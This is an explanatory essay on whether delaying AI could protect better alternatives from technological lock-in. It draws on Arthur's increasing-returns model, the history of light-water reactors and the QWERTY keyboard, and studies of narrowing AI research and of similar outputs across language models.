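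One commenter rejected steering altogether, arguing that ordinary humans probably can't predict a future full of minds far beyond their own, let alone steer it precisely. The commenter concluded that people should stop hesitating once an acceptable outcome is reasonably likely. But people can gain from waiting without steering precisely. In the example with two kinds of AI, they gain about 3 points if they identify the better kind 60 per cent of the time. Whether that gain justifies the wait depends on how long the wait is, and nobody knows whether people would identify the better kind that often.

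### Whose best future, and who would enforce the wait

Several of Grace's readers worried more about politics than about prediction. One objected that people have different values and so disagree about which future is best, and was therefore unsure about pursuing Grace's programme in particular.

Suppose two groups of equal size disagree. The first values future A at 80 and future B at 20, and the second values A at 20 and B at 80. Waiting to replace A with B only moves the benefit from one group to the other. But if a third future is worth 60 to both, the total rises from 100 to 120, and the group that preferred A still gets most of what it wanted. Disagreement therefore weakens the case for waiting for anybody's favourite future much more than it weakens the case for looking for one that most people would accept.

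Speed doesn't avoid the disagreement, because the first future also reflects somebody's values, mainly those of the companies and states that get there first. Delay does change who chooses. In an earlier discussion, Barnett argued that the best way to advance your own values is generally to be alive when advanced AI arrives. A commenter, Pivocajs, replied that the outcome also depends on how much the builders reflect on their values and whether they are racing each other, and expected improvements in both to matter more than any drift in values between generations. Somebody who expects the next generation to be more authoritarian would reach the opposite conclusion.

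Another of Grace's readers agreed that delaying AI would be well worth it if it made a better outcome more likely, but doubted that it would. The reader argued that the coordination needed to enforce a delay would probably restrict people's freedoms, making the typical future somewhat worse. It would also increase the chance of permanent totalitarian rule, which would further lower the average value of the future.

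A made-up example shows how strong this objection could be. Suppose the default future is worth 50 and a well-used delay would raise that to 60. If enforcing the delay brings a one-in-six chance of a permanent tyranny worth nothing, the expected gain disappears. If the delay would raise the value only to 51, a chance of about 2 per cent is enough to cancel the gain.

The objection is weaker against the safety argument. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can accept intrusive controls, because almost any government people could survive is better than extinction. Without a catastrophe to prevent, the same controls are much harder to justify. The lost-opportunity argument therefore fits best with measures that need little coercion, such as public funding for neglected kinds of AI, and fits badly with worldwide surveillance of research. But mild measures might buy very little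 time.

Waiting would also leave people exposed to dangers other than AI. A commenter called Arepo noted on Barnett's page that a nuclear war or a pandemic might end civilisation in any year that humanity remains in its present state, and that faster progress might get it through this period sooner. The point is stronger under Grace's assumption that AI carries no risk of extinction, because safe AI might reduce the other risks. If those risks came to 0.1 per cent a year and AI would remove them, a five-year wait would lose about half a per cent of the future's value. A fairly small improvement in the choice of AI would make up for that loss.

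### Lukas Gloor's proposal and Barnett's reply

Grace's essay doesn't specify what careful people would do with their time. Lukas Gloor made some suggestions in a February 2025 comment on Barnett's page. Gloor granted, for the sake of argument, Barnett's view that AI systems' values might matter as much as human values, and that a future full of AI systems might be worth as much as one under human control. Gloor then asked whether it wouldn't still make sense to pause and study how to give those systems a good start.

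Gloor wanted people to study what character AI systems should have, including social instincts (or at least no antisocial ones) and traits that help them form peaceful coalitions. Gloor also mentioned tools for cooperation, such as better lie detectors and reliable sources of information. The starting conditions might matter too, such as whether AI systems start out competing against each other or the first of them can proceed slowly and deliberately. Gloor added that developers might as well make the systems kind to humans, because humans already exist and have plans that their deaths would frustrate.

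These proposals don't require anyone to prefer humans to machines, or even to know which future is best. Peaceful coalitions would be useful in most futures that people might want. Not all of the proposals need a pause, since engineers could work on lie detectors while AI development continued at full speed. Starting conditions are a much stronger reason to slow down, because a race itself creates the competition that Gloor wanted to avoid.

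Barnett replied the next day that extra time might make AI systems worse as well as better. Researchers could spend it aligning AI with human interests in ways that entrench particular biases, protect existing social structures and reduce moral diversity. Development at the default pace might allow more variety and freedom in how people shape AI. Barnett also expected a pause to delay medical advances and require controls more burdensome than those on nuclear weapons. Barnett preferred to offer AI systems legal rights and a peaceful place in society, and to constrain anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence.

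Barnett is right that the value of time depends on who uses it and for what. During its short halts in 2026, OpenAI repaired its containment and extended its monitoring, which were definite tasks that its staff could check. "Make AI better by an impartial standard" is a much vaguer task, and a government or company could easily replace the standard with its own preferences.

Barnett's argument shows that a pause is not automatically an improvement, but it gives no evidence that the default pace, which Barnett prefers, produces more diversity. Speed may reduce the variety Barnett wants to protect if early success attracts money, users and trained staff to one method. Companies can also entrench their biases quickly.

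Barnett and Gloor disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Barnett conceded that a short pause of known length might bring some benefits if it were guaranteed to be spent improving how people build AI and had no other downsides. Gloor had proposed a pause only until people knew whether they could influence the traits in question. They disagreed mainly about whether any real pause would stay within such limits.

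### How this slowdown would differ from the safety version

A slowdown for safety gives researchers time to make a dangerous system controllable. If they succeed with large language models, that reason to wait is gone. A slowdown to protect better alternatives gives people time to compare kinds of AI and improve those that lag behind. Making language models perfectly safe wouldn't complete that work, and might make it harder, because a safe language model would spread faster.

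The two versions would also restrict different activities. Under the safety argument, developers can keep selling harmless products while they stop the riskiest research. Under Grace's argument, a harmless product could be part of the problem if people depend on it so heavily that they never try anything else. Bill Benzon, who reposted the essay on his blog *New Savanna*, worried about a generation of researchers who know only language models. By contrast, a large experiment confined to one laboratory might do little to entrench a technology, even though it could be the most dangerous thing a company does.

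Research into other kinds of AI would have to continue, and preferably speed up, so that people could learn whether those kinds were better. Supporters of this slowdown would also want small trials of the leading kind, to know what they are comparing the others with. The slowdown would mainly limit how fast the leading kind grows and spreads.

It is harder to say when a slowdown meant to keep better alternatives open should end than when one meant for safety should. Grace had listed, among the common objections to slowing AI for safety, the complaint that people would never build powerful AI and would die when the sun swallows the Earth. Supporters of the safety argument can reply that the slowdown would end once, for example, the risk was shown to have fallen below some level, but nobody can show that no better kind of AI remains to be found.

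Still, people should stop looking for a better AI when the delay from another round of searching would lose more than the search is likely to gain, even if they haven't found the best possible kind. In the earlier example, each kind is worth between 0 and 100. If earlier discoveries stay available and the best kind so far is worth 50, examining one more will improve the result by 12.5 on average. If the best so far is worth 80, the average improvement is only 2. So if the delay from each examination loses 2 points of benefit, people should settle for anything worth 80 or more, and if it loses more than 12.5, they should accept a first kind worth 50. In reality they would have to estimate both the values and the losses from waiting, and companies and governments with a stake in the answer would make many of the estimates.

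## Light-water reactors: a design chosen in a hurry

Testing Grace's argument requires a technology that people adopted quickly while promising alternatives were within reach. Nuclear power is the best-documented candidate. Most reactors in use today descend from one that the United States Navy developed for submarines. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan argued that other designs might have served power companies better, but that governments and manufacturers were in too much of a hurry to find out.

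### How a small lead becomes permanent

Cowan's history applies a theory by Brian Arthur, who also devised the example of the slow starter that never gets going. In that example everyone has the same tastes. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) considers the case where tastes differ.

In Puffert's numerical version, half of the adopters prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, each by 2 points. Each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 point to its payoff for later adopters, because builders and users learn from experience.

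| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of B |
| People who prefer B | 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A | 10, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of B |

People arrive one at a time in random order, and each takes whichever technology pays more at that moment. At first they all follow their own preference, and the lead goes up and down like a running count of heads and tails. But a lead of 20 adoptions is worth 2 points, which is enough to cancel anyone's preference. If 81 people have chosen A and 60 have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 16.1 from A and only 16 from B, and so chooses A. Everyone who comes later also chooses A, so the gap keeps growing.

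If the two technologies start even, each is equally likely to win, and it takes about 440 adoptions on average before one takes a decisive lead. But if one has ten adoptions before the market opens, it wins 74 per cent of the time, and if it has 21, it always wins.

The worse technology may also win. If B gives everyone 1 point more than in the table, it becomes the better technology for the population as a whole. A still wins 26 per cent of the time from an equal start, and 74 per cent of the time with a head start of 20 adoptions.

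All of this depends on increasing returns. Some technologies become less attractive with use, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have dammed the best sites. A rival that has fallen behind then wins customers back, and the two share the market. They may also share it if the benefits of experience eventually run out.

In Arthur's model, a small government subsidy can decide which technology wins while the competition is close. Once one technology is far ahead, a small subsidy won't change the outcome, and one large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner.

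### From submarines to power stations

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and fast-moving particles called neutrons. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split more atoms, and a coolant, which carries the heat away to make electricity. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. A heavy-water reactor usually uses water containing a heavier form of hydrogen for both. Other designs combine a graphite moderator with carbon dioxide or helium as the coolant, or use liquid metal or molten salt as the coolant.

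Each combination has drawbacks, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*. Ordinary water is cheap and cools well, but it absorbs neutrons. A light-water reactor therefore needs a small core and enriched uranium, which contains more of the atoms that split easily. Heavy water absorbs far fewer neutrons, so a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, but heavy water is expensive and hard to make.

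A small core is an advantage in a submarine, and the American armed forces already had enriched uranium. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor project, developed one design with pressurised water and another with liquid sodium. The first submarine with a pressurised-water reactor, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Rickover preferred this design largely because it was more reliable, and it was a sensible choice for a submarine.

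The light-water reactor's use in power stations owed more to politics. In Cowan's account, the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in 1949, made the American government impatient to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy. President Eisenhower committed the country to civilian uses in a 1953 speech, and the quickest way to do this was to put a naval reactor on land. The result was the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. According to Soft Machines, it was wholly uneconomic, but it established Westinghouse, its manufacturer, as a supplier of civilian reactors.

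Cowan reports about 100 candidate designs in 1955 and about 12 in 1958. Much of this narrowing was probably sensible, since fuel, moderator and coolant can be combined in many ways and nobody could have afforded to build 100 kinds of power station. But three years is too short to build many reactors and learn from running them, so people must have rejected most of the designs because of calculations or lack of interest, without having seen how they worked in practice.

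In terms of Arthur's model, the Navy was an early adopter with unusual preferences. It paid for the first years of learning about light water. Power companies then used the results, although they didn't need reactors that fit inside a hull and cared much more about the price of electricity.

### Cowan's evidence that the rivals were as good

A head start does no harm if the leading technology is also the best one, so Cowan had to show that light water's rivals were at least as good. One measure is the load factor, the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. In Cowan's figures, light-water reactors averaged 63 per cent and heavy-water reactors 73 per cent. This may be partly because operators can refuel most heavy-water reactors without shutting them down.

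Cowan also cited a Canadian cost comparison that favored heavy water. Canada had made heavy water its national design, so Canadian engineers had far more practice with it than with light water. The comparison can't separate the merits of the design from the skill of the people building it. American comparisons have the same weakness, because American engineers had more practice with light water.

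Cowan's last piece of evidence concerns safety margins. Fuel keeps producing heat after operators stop the chain reaction. If a light-water reactor loses its cooling water, its small core can heat up quickly and melt, as part of the core did at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Gas-cooled reactors have larger cores with a lot of graphite, which warms slowly and gives operators more time. But graphite doesn't make every design safe. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a graphite moderator but was cooled by water, and its chain reaction could speed up as the water boiled.

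Cowan admitted that this evidence was not conclusive. Nobody can compare a mature light-water reactor with an equally mature rival, because no rival received as much money or practice.

More recent figures weaken the case against light water. GreentechLead's *U.S., France, China, Russia, South Korea lead global nuclear power capacity in 2025* reports that American reactors, all of which use light water, ran at 92 per cent of capacity in 2024. The average for reactors worldwide was 83.7 per cent in 2025, according to OGN News' *Nuclear power generation reaches record 2,702 TWh in 2025*. So the design did not limit reactors to 63 per cent. But Arthur's theory would predict such a large improvement in a technology used for decades. Heavy water or gas cooling might or might not have improved as much with the same amount of use.

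Some writers make stronger claims than Cowan did. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents*, by the philosopher Daniel Little, describes the molten-salt reactor as a safer and more economical design that light water blocked. The molten-salt reactor operates at atmospheric pressure and has no cooling water that could flash into steam, so it avoids one serious kind of accident. But the claim that it is more economical rests on engineering arguments and small experiments, which can't show what a fleet of power stations would have cost to build and maintain.

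### What happened to the QWERTY story

The history of the typewriter keyboard is a reason to be careful with stories about lost technologies. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY layout won because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which led new typists to learn the same layout. David cited trials in which a later layout, the Dvorak keyboard, was much better. Arthur had already repeated a report that Dvorak was 35 per cent faster.

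Liebowitz and Margolis replied that these trials were dubious. They preferred others, which suggested that retraining a QWERTY typist on a Dvorak keyboard would never pay for itself. That is a good reason for an office not to switch, but it doesn't show which keyboard is better for a beginner to learn. On that question, Puffert reports that Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimated Dvorak's advantage at about 10 per cent, compared with the 2 to 6 per cent that Liebowitz and Margolis cited.

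David may still be right about why QWERTY won. Liebowitz and Margolis never answered the point about typing schools, and Puffert thinks it depends on how much training the manufacturers themselves provided. But the supposed loss fell from 35 per cent to between 2 and 10 per cent when people examined the evidence. Showing that history decided an outcome does not show that the outcome was bad. Cowan's evidence that history decided the choice of light-water reactors is much stronger than Cowan's evidence that the choice was bad.

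### What the American demonstrations found

Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Innovation Pathway Study*, written for the US Department of Energy, that light water's rivals failed in the United States mainly because light water was the most economical and reliable design in the government's own experiments and demonstrations.

From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, helped electricity companies to build demonstration plants of several kinds. The rivals had a bad time:

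- The Piqua plant in Ohio, which used an organic liquid in place of water, started its chain reaction two years after its builders had finished it. The Commission ended its support for the design in 1963.
- The Hallam plant, with a graphite moderator and sodium cooling, suffered equipment failures and long delays. The Commission gave up on the design in 1964.
- The Fermi plant near Detroit was a fast breeder reactor, a type that can make more fuel than it uses. It began operating in 1963 and had a core meltdown in 1966.
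- Two heavy-water projects ran into delays and operating problems, and only one of them produced a working plant.

Meanwhile, light-water plants such as Dresden and Yankee Rowe worked well enough for General Electric and Westinghouse to start selling full-scale versions. This is much better evidence than a theoretical comparison, because it comes from plants that companies actually built.

Still, light water had a head start. By the end of 1957, the United States had started seven experimental power reactors that used light water, one that used sodium and graphite, and one that used an organic liquid, according to a list compiled by Gillespie and colleagues. The first heavy-water reactor on the list started in 1960. When the demonstrations began, engineers had already made many of their early mistakes with light water in small experiments, while the designers of rival plants were still making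 theirs at full size and in public.

Some light-water plants failed as well. Pathfinder, which added a stage to heat the steam further, never entered commercial operation because that stage was too difficult. This did little damage to the design's reputation because several other light-water plants were running. But Piqua and Hallam were the only demonstration plants of their kinds, so each failure ended a line of development.

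Haste also harmed the rival designs. A small experimental breeder reactor had melted down in 1955, and the Commission's safety advisers wanted more research before anyone built a large one. The Commission let its contract for Fermi take effect before the licensing hearings had finished. Hallam's engineers departed significantly from the successful experiment they were meant to scale up. A more patient programme might have given both designs a fairer test, though both might still have failed.

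Cowan and the Department of Energy study partly address different questions. The study shows which design worked best in the United States in the early 1960s, and there is little doubt about that. Cowan wanted to know which design would have been best if all of them had been developed equally, which the American demonstrations can't show.

### Britain's large trial of gas cooling

Britain did give one of the rivals, the gas-cooled reactor, a long trial, but its preference for that design also had a military origin. Its first plutonium reactors, at Windscale in north-west England, supplied material for bombs. They had to use natural uranium because Britain had not yet built an enrichment plant, and natural uranium required a graphite moderator. They used air as the coolant, and their successors used carbon dioxide. Calder Hall, which opened next door in 1956, was designed mainly to produce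 plutonium but also supplied electricity.

In the 1960s Britain rejected the American light-water design for its second generation of nuclear power stations and chose its own advanced gas-cooled reactor. Some critics consider this one of the worst decisions a British government has made. Dungeness B, the first of the new stations to be ordered, took 17 years to start up, but the later Torness station in Scotland took eight years to build. Soft Machines notes that Torness's estimated cost in 1980 was close to the final cost of Sizewell B, a pressurised-water station that also took eight years. An estimate and a final cost are not quite comparable, but the figures suggest that the gas-cooled design was not a disaster once builders had experience with it.

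Jones attributes the British decision mostly to lock-in on a national scale. British engineers had expertise in gas cooling and took pride in it, and many thought it technically superior. Alan Cottrell, the government's chief scientific adviser in the early 1970s, also had serious doubts about the safety of pressurised-water reactors.

Atomic Insights' *Letter from the Editor* reports that, as late as 1973, gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France had produced more electricity in total than pressurised-water reactors. If accumulated experience alone decided the winner, as in the simplest version of Cowan's story, gas cooling should have been ahead.

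One explanation is that light-water reactors really were cheaper, as most buyers outside Britain decided. Another is that total output up to 1973 was an outdated measure of experience. American companies had by then ordered a great many light-water plants, and anyone choosing a reactor could see where the engineers, suppliers and future customers would be. Both explanations are probably partly true. The British case shows that a large country could keep an alternative going for decades, but also that a long trial of a rival doesn't guarantee a better result.

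### Ordering before the results were in

The haste was most striking in the years after the demonstrations. In 1963 General Electric offered to build complete nuclear power stations at a fixed price, and Westinghouse soon followed. They sold about 14 plants this way and lost a lot of money on them, but the low prices convinced other buyers that the technology was mature. In the year and a half after the offers ended, power companies ordered 44 more plants at their own financial risk.

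Liebowitz and Margolis saw selling below cost as a way to rescue a product that starts slowly, but the companies that sold reactors below cost were promoting the design that was already ahead. Farsighted sellers can still make lock-in more likely, because the firms that can best afford to lose money on early customers may be the ones with the leading product.

Gillespie and colleagues found that power companies had already ordered 70 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly the output of 70 large reactors, by the time the first full-scale commercial plants of both main light-water types were operating at the end of the 1960s. About 45 companies had ordered or built a nuclear plant before Oyster Creek, the first one ordered with purely private finance, started up in late 1969. Nobody knew at the time what the plants would cost to build or run.

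Light-water reactors cost far more than expected. After inflation, the average construction cost of plants begun in 1974 and 1975 was 440 per cent higher than that of plants begun in 1966 and 1967. Builders kept moving to larger and more complicated reactors, regulators demanded more safety equipment, and about half of the companies bought only one reactor and so never used what they had learned. Gillespie and colleagues couldn't determine how much each cause contributed. Orders almost stopped after 1975, and customers cancelled every plant they ordered between then and 2000.

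A delay would very likely have been useful here. If buyers had waited five years to see what the first light-water plants cost, they could have ordered fewer plants, ordered simpler ones, or insisted on a standard design. But they would have known no more about how the alternatives compared, because nobody was building full-scale commercial versions of them in the United States.

The delay would also have done harm. At a load factor of 63 per cent, 70 gigawatts of capacity produces about 390 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.9 trillion over five years. Other power stations, many of them burning coal, would have had to supply most of that, and their pollution would have killed people. But the rush may have led to fewer reactors in the end, since rising costs were the main reason companies stopped ordering them.

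### Why a delay needs trials

People can adopt the worse technology even when nobody is in a hurry. Cowan pointed out that an ideal planner, who has no political motives and makes no errors of reasoning, may still settle on the worse of two designs because trying the other stops being worthwhile.

Suppose, for example, that a rival design has an even chance of being better than the leading one. First plants often go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the design, so suppose also that a demonstration plant succeeds 60 per cent of the time if the rival is better and 20 per cent of the time if it is worse. The chance that the rival is better falls to 33 per cent after one failure and to 20 per cent after two. If another demonstration is worth paying for only when that chance is above 25 per cent, the planner should stop after two failures.

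Even a planner who does everything right will abandon 16 per cent of the rival designs that are better, because they fail twice in a row. With no further attempts to build them, nobody discovers the mistake.

Waiting wouldn't help this planner, because after ten years without a new plant the chance that the rival is better would still be 20 per cent. Cheaper trials would help. If they made a demonstration worth paying for whenever that chance was above 15 per cent, the planner would build a third plant, and would abandon only about 6 per cent of good designs after an unbroken run of failures.

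A slowdown can protect better alternatives only if people use the time to test them. The tests have to run alongside work on the leading design, because each year engineers spend on that design alone makes its rivals look worse. The tests also have to finish before buyers commit. The United States did try several reactor designs, but it gained more experience with light water first, and manufacturers were selling light-water reactors at a loss before some of the other demonstrations were finished.

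Two papers from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, support testing designs in parallel. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, observed that because engineers had developed many kinds of reactor, the failure of one project did not disrupt the whole effort. She advised against concentrating development on a single project, and warned that governments distort a technology when they use it for national prestige. DeLeon (1976), in *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies*, found that the countries with the most successful programmes had typically developed several types. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because rich countries with large programmes could afford several types and would probably have done well anyway.

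Parallel trials are expensive, and most of the money goes on designs that nobody will use. Arthur recognised this and considered who might pay. Pioneers could have a right to compensation from later users, but latecomers can easily avoid a right that covers only a narrow version of a technology, and one that covers the whole technology discourages other people from exploring. Governments could instead fund promising but unpopular options, although officials may struggle to tell which ones are promising.

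Reopening the choice later is harder still. Regulators wrote their rules with light water in mind, and Understanding Society reports that a company developing a molten-salt reactor expected certification and licensing to take at least ten years. In Nuclear Engineering International, John Lindberg suggests that new designs might get started in niche markets, such as industrial heat or the treatment of nuclear waste. He doubts that a crisis would help, because people who lose confidence in light-water reactors are more likely to give up nuclear power than to try another kind.

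Light-water reactors have kept their lead for half a century. Pressurised-water reactors became the most common type in the 1970s, and their number is still growing, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. Of the ten construction starts for 2026 in the association's *Reactor Database*, eight are light-water reactors, one is a heavy-water reactor in India, and one is a gas-cooled reactor in China. The path dependence is strong, but a country with enough money and patience can still build another design.

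### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of the conditions that favoured light water are also present in AI. Rivalry between states encourages governments to value early success over careful comparison. The leading method improves as people use it, and engineers, suppliers and regulators adapt to it. People have already designed chips and built research careers around language models, for example. Companies may also sell below cost to win users before anyone knows how well the alternatives would work.

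Early customers may also have unusual needs. A submarine commander wanted a compact reactor, and a company that buys AI may want a system that replaces staff. These needs could favour a different kind of AI from the one best for people in general, even if every buyer chooses sensibly.

In other respects, AI looks less prone to lock-in than reactors. A reactor may run for 60 years, whereas OpenAI released several models in September 2026. An office can replace one AI system with another much more easily than a power company can replace a reactor core. AI might also help researchers develop its own competitors. Rickover had unusual control over one large programme, while several AI laboratories are working on similar ideas, so restraint by one might not change which kind of AI comes first.

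But the possible loss is larger with AI. All reactors produce the same electricity, so a poor choice mainly affects its price, the amount of waste and the risk of accidents. The United States' choice of light water did not stop Canada from using heavy water. Different kinds of AI might lead to societies that have little in common, and a very capable system might let its owners stop anyone else from building another kind.

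It may also be harder to know what to test in AI. By the 1950s engineers could list the plausible moderators and coolants and work out roughly how each combination would behave, but nobody has a comparable list for AI. Parallel trials are more practical than they were for reactors, because small experiments with new AI methods can take weeks instead of years. However, a method that does well in a small experiment may not do well in a large system. This happened with reactors too, when the Hallam plant failed even though it was based on a smaller experiment that had worked.

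## Language models and the narrowing of AI research

In AI, large language models are the method with the early lead. In *Katja Grace*, an April 2024 repost of Grace's essay, Bill Benzon praised language models as a very powerful technology but complained that heavy investment in them left less money for other architectures (basic designs for AI systems). He also expected the narrow training of researchers to be hard to correct, because eventually there may be nobody left who can teach anything else.

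Benzon gave no figures. The complaint matters only if language models are taking money and people away from other approaches, rather than just bringing more into the field, and if at least one of the neglected approaches is worth having.

### How one method pulls ahead

Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer relates all the words in a passage to each other at once by multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs), which chipmakers developed for video games and animation, happen to be very good at this multiplication. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), this kind of luck often determines which ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

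Hooker's main example is the neural network, the family of systems that includes transformers. Researchers had invented the usual method of training these networks by 1963 and had applied it to networks with many layers by 1989. But the ordinary processors of the time were bad at multiplying grids of numbers, so large networks were impractical. The popular programming languages for AI, LISP and Prolog, suited a rival approach, in which programmers write knowledge as logical rules. Neural networks became popular only after researchers started using GPUs, originally developed for video games, in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did it with two cores and four GPUs.

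This history supports Benzon only in part. Neural networks were a good idea that went decades without suitable chips. But the rule-based approach lost its lead even though it had the money, the programming languages and the trained staff. Researchers also had about thirty years to compare the two approaches, yet neural networks recovered because of a chip that engineers had designed for another purpose, not because progress was slow.

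Hooker expects such escapes to become harder as chips become more specialised. In 2020 a new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it made economic sense only if it would be used for more than three years. Designers therefore had to guess which computations people would still want five or six years later, and the safe guess was the calculations behind today's neural networks. Capsule networks, an image-recognition method designed to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it, instead of writing one word after another. Nobody knows whether either idea would have been important. *Beyond Moore's Law* also points out that progress can be faster when everyone works on what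 existing chips do well.

Software and habits add to the lead. *Convergence* (2026), an essay on why AI projects around the world have become alike, describes how researchers came to favour designs that ran well on Nvidia's GPUs. They write their models with the same few programming tools, train them on much the same text from the web, and compare them on the same benchmarks, or standard tests. Employers look for people who know those tools. Someone with an unfamiliar design may have to write much of the software alone and then compete on tests that others have practised for years.

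Computing power may be the largest obstacle. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power produces better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for more computing power. The computing power used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). At that rate, a university team whose computing power stayed the same would fall behind by a factor of about 4,000 in five years. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from universities. An American pilot scheme for sharing computing power supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to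 run a permanent version. By Hooker's figures, that sum is roughly the cost of developing one inexpensive chip.

These are the increasing returns of Arthur's model, but they don't explain how transformers first got ahead. *Convergence* notes that transformers displaced their rivals well before investors rushed in, when OpenAI had only about 50 employees, and did so on tests that existed before the boom. Like light water in the American demonstrations, transformers seem to have won the first contest fairly, though they ran on chips that suited them.

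### Is AI research getting narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) made the first large attempt to measure this narrowing in *A narrowing of AI research?*, which cites light-water reactors as one of its warnings. They searched 1.84 million papers in an online archive for those about AI, used an algorithm to sort their contents into topics, and measured diversity in three ways. One measure depends on how evenly researchers divide their attention between topics, another on how different the topics are, and the third on both. The two that include evenness rose strongly after 2012 but stopped rising in 2017, although the number of papers was growing very fast.

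Klinger and colleagues also found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but two of their other results weaken this evidence. When they compared individual organisations and allowed for how much each published, the difference was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in only five of eighteen versions of the calculation. Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, were also among the narrowest institutions.

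Companies don't write or pay for most AI research either. They funded 11 per cent of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9 per cent in 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), though papers funded by the largest companies get more citations. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted 4,851 papers from universities on large general-purpose models, and 1,425 from companies. So many academics work on the dominant method, whether from conviction or because that is where the jobs and citations are. This fits Benzon's worry about education better than the idea that companies impose their preferences on everyone else.

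More recent studies disagree about whether the narrowing has continued. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much pairs of papers differ in their words and technical terms, from 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions to 1 if they have none in common. The average difference hardly changed in mathematics and physics between 2015 and 2025. In computer science it fell at a nearly constant rate, which they attribute to researchers concentrating on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and AI that generates text and images.

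The fall began years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and it has been slightly slower since 2021. The commercial race of the last four years therefore didn't start the narrowing and doesn't seem to have accelerated it. Some of the fall may come from changes in writing style. Computer scientists increasingly organise their papers in the same way, and in biomedicine Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of an apparent fall to standard wording about licences and authors' contributions.

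Counts of papers at five leading AI conferences, by Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, allow a more direct test of whether language models are crowding out other work:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with language models among their keywords | fewer than 340 | 3,720 |
| All other papers | about 8,400 | 16,080 |
| Total | 8,733 | 19,800 |

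The share of the papers that listed language models as a keyword rose from less than 4 per cent to 19 per cent, but the number of other papers nearly doubled. On these figures, most other kinds of research became a smaller part of the field without losing researchers. The keyword count probably understates the influence of language models, since a paper can rely on one without listing it.

Some fields did stop growing. Papers on neural machine translation at the main language-processing conference peaked at 64 in 2019. Work on discourse parsing, the analysis of how sentences in a text relate to each other, has levelled off or declined. Discourse parsing involves something close to the knowledge of language that Benzon wanted AI researchers to have. Researchers may have left these problems because language models now handle them well. That is a good reason to stop writing papers about them,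 but the expertise still disappears.

*Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes, contrary to Bekkerman and colleagues, that AI research is broadening. It counts up to 408 new topics a month and finds that the spread of papers across topics has been stable, equivalent to an even split among about 240 topics. Language models, the most common topic, account for 13.6 per cent of papers.

Both findings can be true, because researchers can study different topics using the same method. *Paper Espresso* also reports that researchers who work on diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, have been moving from an older type of network to transformers. Diffusion remains a separate topic, but its models are coming to use the same type of network as the rest of the field. The lost-opportunity argument depends on how many fundamentally different ways of building AI people are still developing,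 and none of these studies counts them.

### Different companies, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether competition between companies would still give users some variety if research is concentrating on one method. The study collected 50 answers from each of 25 language models to each of 100 open-ended questions, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers compared it to a river.

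Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that such scores are hard to interpret, because any two answers to the same question have a lot in common. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the answers still likened time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects tested. Changing the instructions alone also made the answers more varied.

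Neither team compared the models with people, who might also think of a river. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites another study that compared the two on creative tasks and found that models resembled each other much more than people did.

Kim and colleagues studied mistakes, which matter more than metaphors if people want to check one model against another. They looked at 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even if they came from different companies.

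They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so unfairness doesn't explain the whole gap. But a good applicant whom one model underrates is likely to get low ratings from the others too.

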